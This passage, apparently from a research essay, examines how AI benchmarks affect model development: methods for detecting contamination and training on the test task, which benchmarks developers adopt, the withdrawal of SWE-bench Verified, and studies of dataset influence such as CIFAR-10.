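Developers are probably already working on any skill that models lack and many people care about. Scores on a new benchmark for such a skill would tend to rise quickly after its release even if no developer ever looked at it, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole rise to the benchmark. Subtracting the change on a control test helps only if the control measures a skill that was equally likely to improve at the time, which is the parallel trends assumption again.

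### Looking for a sudden break

Economists often deal with a steady trend by concentrating on a narrow window around the date, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The researcher fits one trend line to the models before the release and another to the models after it, then measures the gap between the lines at the date itself:

jump = predicted score just after − predicted score just before

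If scores would otherwise have risen smoothly through the benchmark's release date, a jump at that date is the benchmark's effect. This assumption is weaker than parallel trends because it allows a trend of any steepness and requires no control group.

Unfortunately, models don't improve smoothly. OpenAI's 55-point gain on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness came between two successive models, months after the benchmark's release. If somebody had released a similar set of games in August 2026, between those two models, the method would have produced a very large estimated effect, even if the games had no influence on training. Zhu found that prices also change unevenly. Two of the 18 monthly changes in the price of a given level of ability between January 2025 and July 2026 accounted for half of the total fall, and most of the movement in those two months came from newly listed models.

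Also, few models come out near any one date. If six developers each release four models a year, about eight models will come out within 60 days of a benchmark's release, four before and four after. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the difference in average scores is about ±17 points. Fitting a trend line to each group of four would make the interval wider.

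A benchmark is also unlikely to affect scores suddenly, because changes in training take time to reach a released model. So a sharp jump in scores on the day a benchmark is released more likely reflects a major new model that happened to appear that week. Researchers can check for such coincidences by testing whether the jump is unusual compared with those on many dates when no benchmark came out. Because scores rise in large steps as new models appear, many of these placebo jumps will be large too.

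### Dating the questions instead of the models

Most studies that use dates compare one model's performance on questions published before and after its data cutoff, instead of comparing models trained before and after a benchmark's release. Thousands of questions can lie on either side of a cutoff, and nobody chose the cutoff with those questions in mind.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, did this with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. They collected 8,116 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, of which 1,378 came out after the cutoff. A simple comparison of old and new problems could go wrong if the problems had become harder, so they also counted how often GitHub, a site where programmers share code, mentioned each problem. If a model has learned from copies of a problem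 and its solution, it should do better on widely copied problems, but only on those from before the cutoff. Their regression was

result ~ (difficulty + GitHub mentions) × after cutoff

where the multiplication allows the effects of difficulty and popularity to change at the cutoff.

Before the cutoff, each unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's program passed a given check (95% interval 3.9% to 5.1%). After the cutoff, the increase in odds was 0.0% (−1.4% to +1.4%). This is quite persuasive, because harder problems alone wouldn't make the association disappear. The evidence for GPT-3.5-Turbo is weaker, because its increase fell from 2.5% to 1.4% and the two intervals overlap.

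The same study looked at Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles. Neither model solved any of the 73 puzzles published after the cutoff, so nobody can estimate whether popularity still helped on them. On Codeforces, difficulty hurt the models less on the newer problems than on the older ones, so something besides exposure may also have changed around the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues say they can't rule out a hidden factor that affected both exposure and performance.

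Li and Flanigan compared whole datasets by testing 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to the early open models of 2023, on 16 classification datasets. They checked whether each model beat the trivial strategy of always giving the most common answer. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 model-dataset combinations and newer in the other 56. Models were significantly more likely to beat the trivial strategy on the older datasets. In the 51 combinations with a newer dataset and no other sign of exposure, a model did significantly better than the trivial strategy only once.

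Newer datasets might be harder, so the researchers checked how well models specially trained for each dataset had done, and found no relation between their scores and the dataset's release date. They also found that between two versions of GPT-3, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, which a general improvement in the model would not explain. But the 192 combinations contain only 16 datasets, and one unusually easy old dataset can affect the results of all 12 models. A test that treats the combinations as independent would therefore overstate the strength of the evidence.

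### Tests that renew themselves

Some benchmarks add new questions regularly, which allows the same comparison for each new model. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded the date of each. On problems from LeetCode, one of the contest sites, a DeepSeek model did much worse after August 2023, GPT-4o after October 2023 and Codestral after January 2024. If harder contests had caused these drops, all three models should have dropped at the same time.

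Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured such drops on a later version with 1,055 problems. They compared each model's lead over a group of models with 2025 cutoffs in the 160 days before and after each date tested. Nothing should have changed for the comparison group at those dates. GPT-4o's lead shrank by 9.0 percentage points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shrank by 9.5 points at its own. Neither model showed a significant drop at the other's cutoff or at any of the four remaining dates.

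Differences between programming languages can serve a similar purpose. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on tasks with known dates in four languages. In Java, the model solved 52.0% of the tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. Its success rate in Scala dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%, while in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer on the web, it stayed about the same. This pattern is consistent with GPT-4o having memorized Java and Scala solutions. But its OCaml and Haskell scores were low throughout, so they had less room to fall.

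People also take yearly mathematics contests, so researchers can use the human results to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. Balunovic and colleagues did this when comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school contest. A model that matched a given percentile of contestants in 2025 should match about the same percentile in 2024. Many models did better than that on the 2024 edition, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, and QwQ-Preview-32B by about 40. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest.

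The number of models above the expected line is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 30 questions each year. If the 2024 questions happened to suit language models better than they suited teenagers, every model would be above the line even if none had seen the questions before. The smaller gap on HMMT makes this less likely, but one more contest can't rule it out. The researchers also found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems already online, mostly easy ones, which would make the gap between the years look smaller than it should.

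### Whether a drop means that a model saw the answers

A model can do worse on newer questions without having memorized the older ones. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions about future events, such as those on prediction markets. They used only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so no model could have seen an outcome in training. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, probably because what a model knows about the world becomes less useful as time passes after its cutoff.

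The researchers also proved that no quantity of scores can separate this kind of knowledge from memorized answers. Write *m* for a model's average error on questions from before the cutoff, *m₀* for the error it would have made from legitimate knowledge alone, and *L* for the reduction due to leaked outcomes. Then

m = m₀ − L

and the data reveal only *m*. On their scale, errors run from 0 to 1. If a model's average error is 0.15, *L* could be anything from 0 (a skilled model that saw nothing) to 0.85 (a hopeless one that saw a great deal). More questions would pin down *m* but not *L*.

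To estimate *L*, the researcher needs something from outside the test. One option is to assume that legitimate knowledge fades gradually, so any sudden jump in error at the cutoff comes from leaked answers. Regression discontinuity is more believable here than for benchmark releases, because access to answers in the training data stops fairly suddenly. Another option is to use a control model that can't have seen the answers but whose legitimate knowledge changes over time in the same way.

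Zhang and Stadie tested the jump method on two copies of a Qwen model. Both trained on the same 95 million tokens, including news-style articles about the forecasting questions, except that only one copy's articles gave the outcomes. At the artificial cutoff, that copy's advantage over the crowd of human forecasters dropped by 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. The method therefore detected the leak, but the drop was roughly double the 0.024 by which the leaked outcomes had improved the copy's forecasts on average. Most of the outcomes in the articles were "no", and the copy had learned to lean toward "no" on other questions too, which made its forecasts worse after the cutoff and the drop larger.

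With these methods, apparent leaks in recent models mostly disappeared. The researchers compared four leading models with models from other companies and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. They found a jump of 0.078 when they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time, though only 60 questions came from before the cutoff. The comparisons between companies could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so a fair amount of leakage could have gone undetected.

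The opposite mistake is to conclude from a steady score that a model hadn't seen the test data. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to predict how American households had answered economic surveys. The models did as well on survey data released after mid-February 2026, later than most of their training cutoffs, as on earlier data, and the researchers took this as a sign that contamination didn't explain the results.

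That inference is reasonable but not safe, because the wording of the questions can affect whether scores drop after the cutoff. For *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 1,643 questions from dated mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored 2.2 points higher on papers from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. But when three of the models had to fill in terms blanked out of the abstracts of 400 of the papers, they scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. The models' exposure to the papers was the same in both tests. The drop on LiveCodeBench also disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems. A drop is therefore some evidence of exposure, especially if it comes at different dates for different models, but the lack of a drop is weak evidence that a model wasn't exposed.

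### Exposure to questions and the intentions of developers

Even a perfectly measured drop at the cutoff is weak evidence of why the questions were in the training data. LeetCode problems and their solutions are all over the web, and a developer that didn't know about LiveCodeBench would have collected them anyway. The benchmark can't have caused GPT-4o's drop in October 2023, because it came out the following year.

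These studies can also miss deliberate changes in training. Suppose a developer reads about a contest benchmark and buys 50,000 new practice problems in the same style. Its next model will do better on contest problems from both before and after its training cutoff. Both scores rise by the same amount, so a study that compares them finds no effect. The comparison cancels out the effect of training on the test task, which is probably the main way that benchmarks influence developers.

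Comparing models from before and after a benchmark's release would capture that effect, but it has all the timing problems described above. An evaluator can avoid most of them by planning the release carefully.

### Releases designed as experiments

The simplest design is to keep a matched test secret. The makers of the bookkeeping benchmark could write 2,000 questions, publish 1,000 chosen at random and withhold the rest. They would score each developer's last model from before the announcement, and every later model, on both halves. Because the split is random, scores on the two halves should differ only by chance before publication. A gap that opens afterward shows that developers or their data collectors used the public questions.

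Testing gradually exposes the secret questions, so the makers could divide them into four batches of 250 and use a fresh batch each year. Writing twice as many questions is also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors. Outsiders also can't check results on questions they can't see, which is why Balunovic and colleagues prefer public contests.

A random split of similar questions would still miss most of a developer's response, because of spillover between the halves. The makers could measure more of it by randomizing whole topics. They might write questions on 20 topics, such as payroll, sales tax and inventory, then draw ten by lot and publish only those. If payroll is drawn and inventory is not, a developer that wants a good score has a reason to buy payroll tasks but no particular reason to buy inventory tasks. The difference in scores between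 published and unpublished topics then includes the effect of those purchases.

Randomization also makes the statistics more trustworthy. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten topics out of 20, so a permutation test can produce very small p-values. The test assumes that every choice was equally likely, which is true here because the makers drew lots.

Spillover between topics can still make the estimate too small. Choosing topics that are very different from each other reduces this problem, and so does not telling developers which topics are missing.

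The makers could also stagger the dates, publishing three topics in January, three more in July and so on, in random order. A big new model in July might raise scores on every topic, but there would be no reason to expect the largest gains on the topics randomly assigned to January. Staggering also shows how long developers take to respond. Roberts and colleagues recommend staggered releases for a different reason, to keep some questions newer than the latest models.

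Finally, the makers should register the analysis before they see any scores. They need to decide which models count as "before", which harness to use, whether to measure in points or log-odds, and what to do if a company withdraws a model. Zhu shows why this matters. An early version of that paper included August 2026, the only month with prices from a different kind of source, and found that prices had fallen by 0.73 a year on a logarithmic scale. After looking at the August data, Zhu decided to end the analysis in July, which lowered the figure to 0.51. Zhu had good reasons for the change and disclosed it, but readers could judge it only because they could compare it with a registered plan. The test was impossible for seven of the ten benchmarks, which suggests that any such plan should also include a count of the models available on each side of the date.

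### How small an effect ten developers could reveal

Even a well-designed experiment would have only about ten developers to study. As an illustration, suppose an evaluator calculates for each of ten developers how much more its score rose on the published questions than on the unpublished ones. Suppose these gaps have a standard deviation of 8 points across developers. The standard error of the average gap is

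8 / √10 = 2.5 points

and with ten developers the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, or about ±5.7 points. If the average gap is 4 points, the interval runs from −1.7 to 9.7, so the evaluator could rule out neither zero effect nor a rather large one. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect would have to be about 8 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take more than 60 developers, many more than train leading models.

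This interval accounts only for differences between developers. All ten answer the same questions, so if the lottery put easier questions in the public half, every developer would show a gap, and adding developers wouldn't help. Suppose the share of models that answer a question correctly has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions. By chance, one half would then typically be about 4 points easier than the other with 100 questions in each half, and about 1.3 points easier with 1,000. Subtracting the gap that older models show on the same questions removes much of this difference, provided that the questions that are easy for old models are also easy for new ones.

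Repeating the experiment also narrows the interval. If the evaluator publishes three batches of topics at different times and each developer's gaps on the three are independent, the standard deviation of its average gap falls from 8 points to 4.6, and the interval shrinks to about ±3.3. In practice the interval will shrink less, because a developer that trains hard for one batch will probably do so for the next. A single round with ten developers would usually detect an average effect of about 9 points, which is how much GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost on newer programming problems, but it would miss a 4-point effect about seven times out of ten.

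## Which new benchmarks do developers adopt, and does research effort follow?

Even a well-designed experiment will find no effect if developers ignore the benchmark, and they ignore most benchmarks. Wang mapped thousands of evaluation papers, but eleven leading developers highlighted only 231 benchmarks when they launched their models in 2025. An ignored benchmark's questions may still leak into training data. But developers don't buy practice tasks for a benchmark or pick checkpoints with it unless they use it, so most of the ways a benchmark can affect training depend on adoption.

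### Publishing a benchmark and adopting one

The effect of publishing a benchmark is usually much smaller than its effect on the developers that adopt it. Suppose the bookkeeping benchmark comes out and two of ten developers adopt it as a result. Each of the two raises the share of bookkeeping tasks in its training data by 5 percentage points, and the other eight change nothing. The average effect of publication is then

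(2/10) × 5 = 1 percentage point

The figure of 5 is the one to use for learning what adopters do with a benchmark, while a funder deciding whether to pay for a new one needs the figure of 1. The funder should lower that figure further to account for the chance that nobody adopts the benchmark.

A researcher who knows only the average change across all ten developers can estimate the effect on adopters by dividing that average (1) by the share of adopters (0.2) to get 5. This estimate is wrong if the benchmark also affects developers that don't adopt it. For example, if the firms that wrote practice tasks for the two adopters sell the same tasks to the other eight developers, the average change will be larger than 1 and the estimate will overstate the effect on adopters.

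### What developers highlighted in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected every benchmark mentioned in the launch announcements of 139 models from 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. By subtraction, about 17 appeared in the announcements of six or more of the 11 developers. The most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, but the fifteenth most popular appeared in only 16.0%.

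This pattern limits what we can learn by comparing adopters with other developers. When only one of 11 developers adopts a benchmark, a permutation test can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Comparisons are also weak for the most popular benchmarks, because few developers are left to serve as controls. The 68 or so benchmarks with two to five adopters are probably the most useful for this comparison.

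Developers also prefer different benchmarks. The table gives some of the popularity rankings that Baack and colleagues calculated within each group of developers or models. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and MMMU contains college-level questions with images.

| Benchmark | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
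| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| MMMU | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |

A study of MMMU that used non-adopters as controls would therefore compare mostly Western developers with mostly Chinese ones, and the two groups may differ in their budgets, chips and customers.

The data cover a single year, so they can't show how long developers keep using a benchmark. Most benchmarks in use were recent, with 71.9% published in the previous three years and 28.1% in 2025 itself. This suggests fast turnover, though the number of new benchmarks has also been growing, which would make recent ones common even if developers never dropped an old one. MMLU, from 2020, was still the tenth most popular. The dates are also not entirely reliable. Baack and colleagues treat SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, as the most widely adopted benchmark published in 2025, but OpenAI published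 it in August 2024.

Criticism may have little influence on whether developers adopt a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 came after that report. But the benchmark was new that year and developers were still adopting it, so mentions might have grown faster without the criticism.

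### Tests that developers don't publish

Baack and colleagues say that the benchmarks highlighted in announcements are partly marketing and are unlikely to reflect a company's full internal testing. For instance, none of the 231 highlighted benchmarks dealt with safety, because developers usually put those results in separate technical documents. A company can also report a benchmark it never used in training by running the finished model on it once before launch.

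Both errors tend to make the estimated effect of adoption too small. Suppose using a benchmark raises scores by 10 points, and three of the ten developers that don't report it use it internally. The ten then gain an average of 3 points from the benchmark, so comparing them with developers that report it gives an effect of 7 points instead of 10.

### Coding benchmarks from October 2025 to October 2026

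*SLR-Eval* (2026) introduces a test of software design. Its appendix surveys the public coding benchmarks reported in both the announcements and the technical documents of models that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI released between October 21, 2025 and October 21, 2026. Thirty-nine releases reported at least one such benchmark, and together they used 26 different benchmarks.

Here too, a few benchmarks were common and most were rare. Terminal-Bench, in which a model works through a computer's command line, appeared in 34 of the 39 releases. SWE-bench Pro appeared in 20, DeepSWE in 18 and SWE-bench Verified in 16. Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE were the only benchmarks that all six developers had reported, and 14 of the 26 benchmarks had been reported by just one developer. HumanEval, a standard test since 2021, appeared in one release. Leading models had reached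 about 95% on it by 2024 or 2025, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), so it no longer distinguished between them.

All six developers reported DeepSWE scores within six months of its release in May 2026, which leaves little time for comparing early adopters with late ones. The first reported scores are also weak evidence about training for the benchmark, because most of those models' training probably happened before DeepSWE existed.

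In 24 of the 26 benchmarks, the task states what the software should do and the grader checks whether the model's program does it. None tests whether the model can judge if the requested behavior is a good idea. If research effort follows benchmarks, models should have improved faster at writing programs to order than at criticizing a design. Running older models on both kinds of test could check this. A single score, such as the best model's low 0.447 out of 1 on *SLR-Eval*'s own test, can't show a trend.

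### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created. Each of the benchmark's 500 problems comes from a real request to fix or extend an open-source Python project. The model writes the change, and hidden tests check it. Over the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

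OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The fault rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

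The audit also found contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reproduced the new line of code and its line numbers from little more than the problem's identifier. As with the LeetCode contest problems, this shows that the models were exposed to the problems in training, but it is little evidence of whether developers intended that.

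Later scores fit the contamination finding fairly well. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on an independent leaderboard had reached 97% by September 2026. The top model therefore failed 15 of the 500 problems, so if nobody had repaired the tests, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed the unstated details from general familiarity with the projects, but getting them right would be much easier for a model that had seen the original fixes.

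OpenAI recommended that other developers stop reporting the benchmark and use SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Other developers seem to have only partly followed this recommendation. According to *Vibe Coding*, the other companies largely stopped publishing a Verified score on release day, but Anthropic continued. Its Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 95.0% in June 2026. The survey in *SLR-Eval* is consistent with this. Anthropic made 11 of the 39 releases, so at least five of the 16 that reported Verified came from other developers, but the survey doesn't include how many of those came after February.

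All six developers reported SWE-bench Pro at some point in the year, but they may not have done so because OpenAI recommended it. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced the benchmark five months before that recommendation, because leading models already scored so highly on Verified. Those high scores gave developers a reason to switch even without OpenAI's advice.

### What a withdrawal can reveal

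Researchers can separate general progress from training for the test better when a benchmark is withdrawn than when one is introduced. After a withdrawal, models keep improving in general, but developers have less reason to prepare them for that benchmark, so scores on it should start to lag behind scores on others. A withdrawn benchmark also has a long record of earlier scores, so researchers can check whether its trend was parallel to those of other benchmarks before the withdrawal.

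Suppose outsiders test two developers' models before one of them withdraws from a benchmark and again a year later. The developer that withdrew gains 4 points on the benchmark and 12 on an unpublished coding test. The one that still reports the benchmark gains 9 and 12. The triple difference is

(4 − 12) − (9 − 12) = −5

and the 5-point shortfall would suggest that the first developer's earlier scores had depended partly on preparing for the test.

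Finding no shortfall would be much harder to interpret. The developer may still use the old benchmark internally, and its old practice tasks and the leaked fixes probably remain in its training data. The benchmark it now targets may also be so similar that preparing for it also prepares the model for the old one, as with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Developers also tend to abandon benchmarks when scores are near the maximum, which leaves little room for a shortfall.

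The reason for the withdrawal also matters. A company might drop a test because its rivals have overtaken it, in which case its relative scores would have been falling anyway. The best cases to study would be withdrawals unrelated to how models were performing. One candidate is MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset that its makers retracted after a privacy controversy.

Such a study needs outsiders to keep testing in the same way, because the developer has stopped publishing scores. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs its own tests on SWE-bench Pro. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 when it used OpenAI's coding tool, but the models did worse with a plain command line. A change of tool between the two dates could therefore easily produce a false effect.

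### Whether researchers follow datasets

Adoption by companies doesn't show that researchers changed what they worked on. In the most detailed statistical study of whether they did, *How small is big enough?*, Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025) examined whether papers that used the CIFAR-10 dataset had more influence than similar papers that used other datasets. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories that a group at the University of Toronto released in 2009.

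They analyzed 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022. The comparison group consisted of papers on other labeled datasets that researchers had used for at least one of the same tasks, such as recognizing objects. The outcomes were citations in patents and in other scientific papers. The model was

expected citations = exp(β × CIFAR-10 + controls)

where "CIFAR-10" equals one if a paper names that dataset and no other, and a separate term covers papers that name it along with others. The controls included the number of authors and references, the share of authors at companies, the field and the year. An estimate of β = 0.418 for patents means e^0.418 − 1, or 52% more citations. From the standard error, the 95% interval is about 9% to 112%. The average paper had only 0.16 patent citations, so a 52% increase amounts to roughly eight more per hundred papers.

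The researchers also split the period after 2014, by which time the best models had surpassed human accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Difference from papers without CIFAR-10 | 2010–2014 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent citations, CIFAR-10 only | +100% | +44% |
| Scientific citations, CIFAR-10 only | +64% | −5% |
| Scientific citations, CIFAR-10 with other datasets | +182% | −29% |

The early differences are statistically significant. Of the later ones, only the −29% difference is significant at the 5% level. The scientific advantage seems to have ended once models had largely solved the dataset, while some of the advantage in patents may have lasted.

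It is doubtful that CIFAR-10 caused these differences. Every paper in the sample came out after the dataset, so the study has no "before" period and is not a difference-in-differences comparison. Researchers also chose their own datasets. A group with a promising new network design may have picked CIFAR-10 because it was quick to run, and the design would have attracted citations on any dataset. The controls don't measure how good an idea was. Souza and colleagues call the study primarily descriptive and recommend looking for outside shocks to the availability of datasets.

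The results also depend on how the researchers classified the papers. They relied on titles, abstracts and keywords, so they missed datasets named only in the main text. Only 4.1% of the papers named CIFAR-10 and no other dataset, and when the researchers counted every paper that named it, the overall patent result was no longer significant. They also left out 23 extremely influential papers, where a dataset might matter most. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which the dataset is named after, helped fund the study, and one of the three researchers is a fellow there.

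The study's interviews are in some ways more informative than its regressions because they describe a mechanism. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said that researchers learned tricks for training deeper networks on CIFAR-10, and that Alex Krizhevsky then applied them to ImageNet to produce AlexNet, the program whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition began the boom in deep learning. Rob Fergus, who helped organize the labeling of CIFAR-10, doubted that AlexNet would have happened without CIFAR-10. These are direct claims about the counterfactual, but they come from people close to the dataset who were recalling events more than a decade later.

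### More datasets, but attention on few of them

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied how concentrated dataset use was in 26,691 machine-learning papers on 133 kinds of task. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median task had a Gini of 0.60 by 2020. A task with four datasets would have that value if one accounted for 70% of uses and the other three for 10% each.

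The Gini coefficient for dataset use, a measure of how concentrated that use is, rose by an estimated 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjustment for the size and age of each task's research community. The trend was weaker for language tasks, where its direction depended on the statistical model. Researchers kept creating new datasets for their tasks but often preferred established ones from other tasks. For example, only 7.49% of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for that purpose. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

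Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, found that influence was even more unequally distributed among the institutions behind recent language model benchmarks. They measured a benchmark's influence by its citations and by how many programmers had bookmarked its code, then divided the credit among its institutions. The Gini coefficient was 0.89, although many more organizations were building models than before. They used a language model to guess the institutions from authors' names and papers, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

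These results are compatible with the many rarely used benchmarks in company announcements, since a few tests can be very popular while hundreds of others are almost never used. But the results don't show that the popular benchmarks influenced what researchers studied. Researchers may converge on a dataset because they already agree on which problem to study and want comparable results. Koch and colleagues suggest that influential institutions shape the research agenda through their datasets, but say testing this was beyond their study's scope.

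### Whether benchmarks follow research instead

Adoption may also result from research effort. A company that has spent a year improving its model at coding will want a coding benchmark to show the improvement, and its scores will rise whether or not the benchmark influences its training. Adopters' next models would then improve faster than other developers' models, just as they would if the benchmark had changed how adopters train.

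Baack and colleagues found that developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported results, and that just over half of these were published in 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built a benchmark called FrontierCode, and explains in *Introducing FrontierCode* that earlier tests such as SWE-bench Verified and Pro were designed for less capable models. In such cases, the developer was clearly working on coding before it built the benchmark.

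CIFAR-10 has a similar history. Geoffrey Hinton's group was already training neural networks on a huge collection of small images, but the labels were unreliable. Hinton and two students, one of them Krizhevsky, had people at a 2008 summer school label some of the images by hand. Three years after the dataset's release, Krizhevsky and Hinton helped create AlexNet. The research led to the dataset, which then probably helped the research, and comparing citations can't separate these two effects.

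The same may be true of AI agents. All 12 strategic-planning benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025 were published that year. It seems more likely that companies were already building agents and needed ways to test them than that the benchmarks drew developers into a neglected area. Even so, a benchmark can strengthen an effort already under way, for example by giving a team a number to report to its managers.

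Older models can partly show whether adopters were already improving faster than other developers on the skill before the benchmark appeared. Records of hiring, data purchases and computing budgets would be better evidence, because a company can work on a skill for months before any released model shows it. However, companies rarely publish these records. The most convincing comparison would use differences in adoption that are unrelated to a company's plans. For example, a benchmark's makers could randomly choose which developers get free testing and technical help in the first six months.

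## Do models do better on benchmarks that developers target?

A developer that adopts a benchmark may train for it, but outsiders rarely see the training and have to infer its effect from scores. Two studies have done this, and their results seem to conflict. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older and newer models on the same benchmarks and attributed nearly all of the newer models' lead to training on the test task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models on different benchmarks and found no significant advantage on the ones that developers report.

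### Older and newer models with equal computation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned for chat. The models date from March 2021 to June 2024 and have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because that is roughly when developers' technical reports began to mention practices that amount to training on the test task.

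Newer models often use more computation, which raises scores by itself, so the researchers fitted

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

where *A* is a model's accuracy and *C* is the computation used in pretraining. Models below the threshold *c* do no better than random guessing, which scores *r* (25% on MMLU). *N* equals one for models from after November 2023, so *θ* is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation. It came out at 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

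The researchers then trained every model on the same practice problems before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the newer and older models differed by only about half a point on either benchmark, and neither difference was significant. The older models had improved far more, presumably because many of the newer ones had already been trained on similar problems. Moving the cutoff between older and newer models to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference.

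Fine-tuning can also damage a model, which might have lowered the newer models' scores to the level of the older ones. It did damage several newer models at first, including Llama 3 8B, so the researchers trained those more gently. To check whether damage explained the result, they reran the MMLU comparison with the best of five learning rates for each newer model and the standard rate for the older ones. The newer models went from half a point behind to half a point ahead, so damage probably doesn't explain the result.

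### Recreating the gap

If training on the test task caused the newer models' lead, giving older models that training should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared each of the larger models from before November 2023 with a copy trained for one pass on the practice material. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. A larger lead makes sense, because all of the copies had this training and perhaps not all of the newer models did. The difference disappeared again when both the originals and the copies received more of this training.

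The researchers also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only the amount of computation used to train each model and its benchmark score. The classifier was right 64.6% of the time for MMLU and 73.9% for GSM8K. When the researchers replaced the older models with versions further trained on 64,000 practice examples, its accuracy fell to about 52% on both benchmarks, barely better than chance.

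Another experiment changed the format of the test questions instead of the models. ARC-Challenge has school science questions and HellaSwag tests common sense, both with four possible answers. Evaluators usually show the model only the question and check which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In MMLU's format, the prompt lists all four answers and the model picks a letter. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

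| Benchmark | Answers not shown | Model picks a letter | Model picks a letter, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are significant. Newer models led only when they had to pick a lettered answer. If they had memorized test items, they should have led in both formats, so they seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more science. This is good evidence that practice with a format helps with new questions in that format but not with the same questions in another format.

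There is no such evidence for GSM8K. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems learns some mathematics as well as the format, and the newer models may have learned it earlier in the same way. If so, their 19-point lead could have been a real advantage in solving word problems, which other models could gain with fairly little training.

### From a gap to a cause

The researchers state their causal assumptions in a diagram. A model's date *N* affects its computation *C* and the amount of training on the test task *T*. Computation also affects *T*, since a larger dataset may contain more test-like material. All three affect accuracy:

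A = f(C) + ψN + γT + noise

Outsiders can't observe *T*, but they may be able to set it. If enough practice gives every model the same *T*, then any lead newer models keep is *ψ*, the effect of everything else that changed over time, and the amount by which their lead shrinks is the effect through *T*. The estimates below are in percentage points, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Source of the newer models' lead | MMLU | GSM8K |
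|---|---|---|
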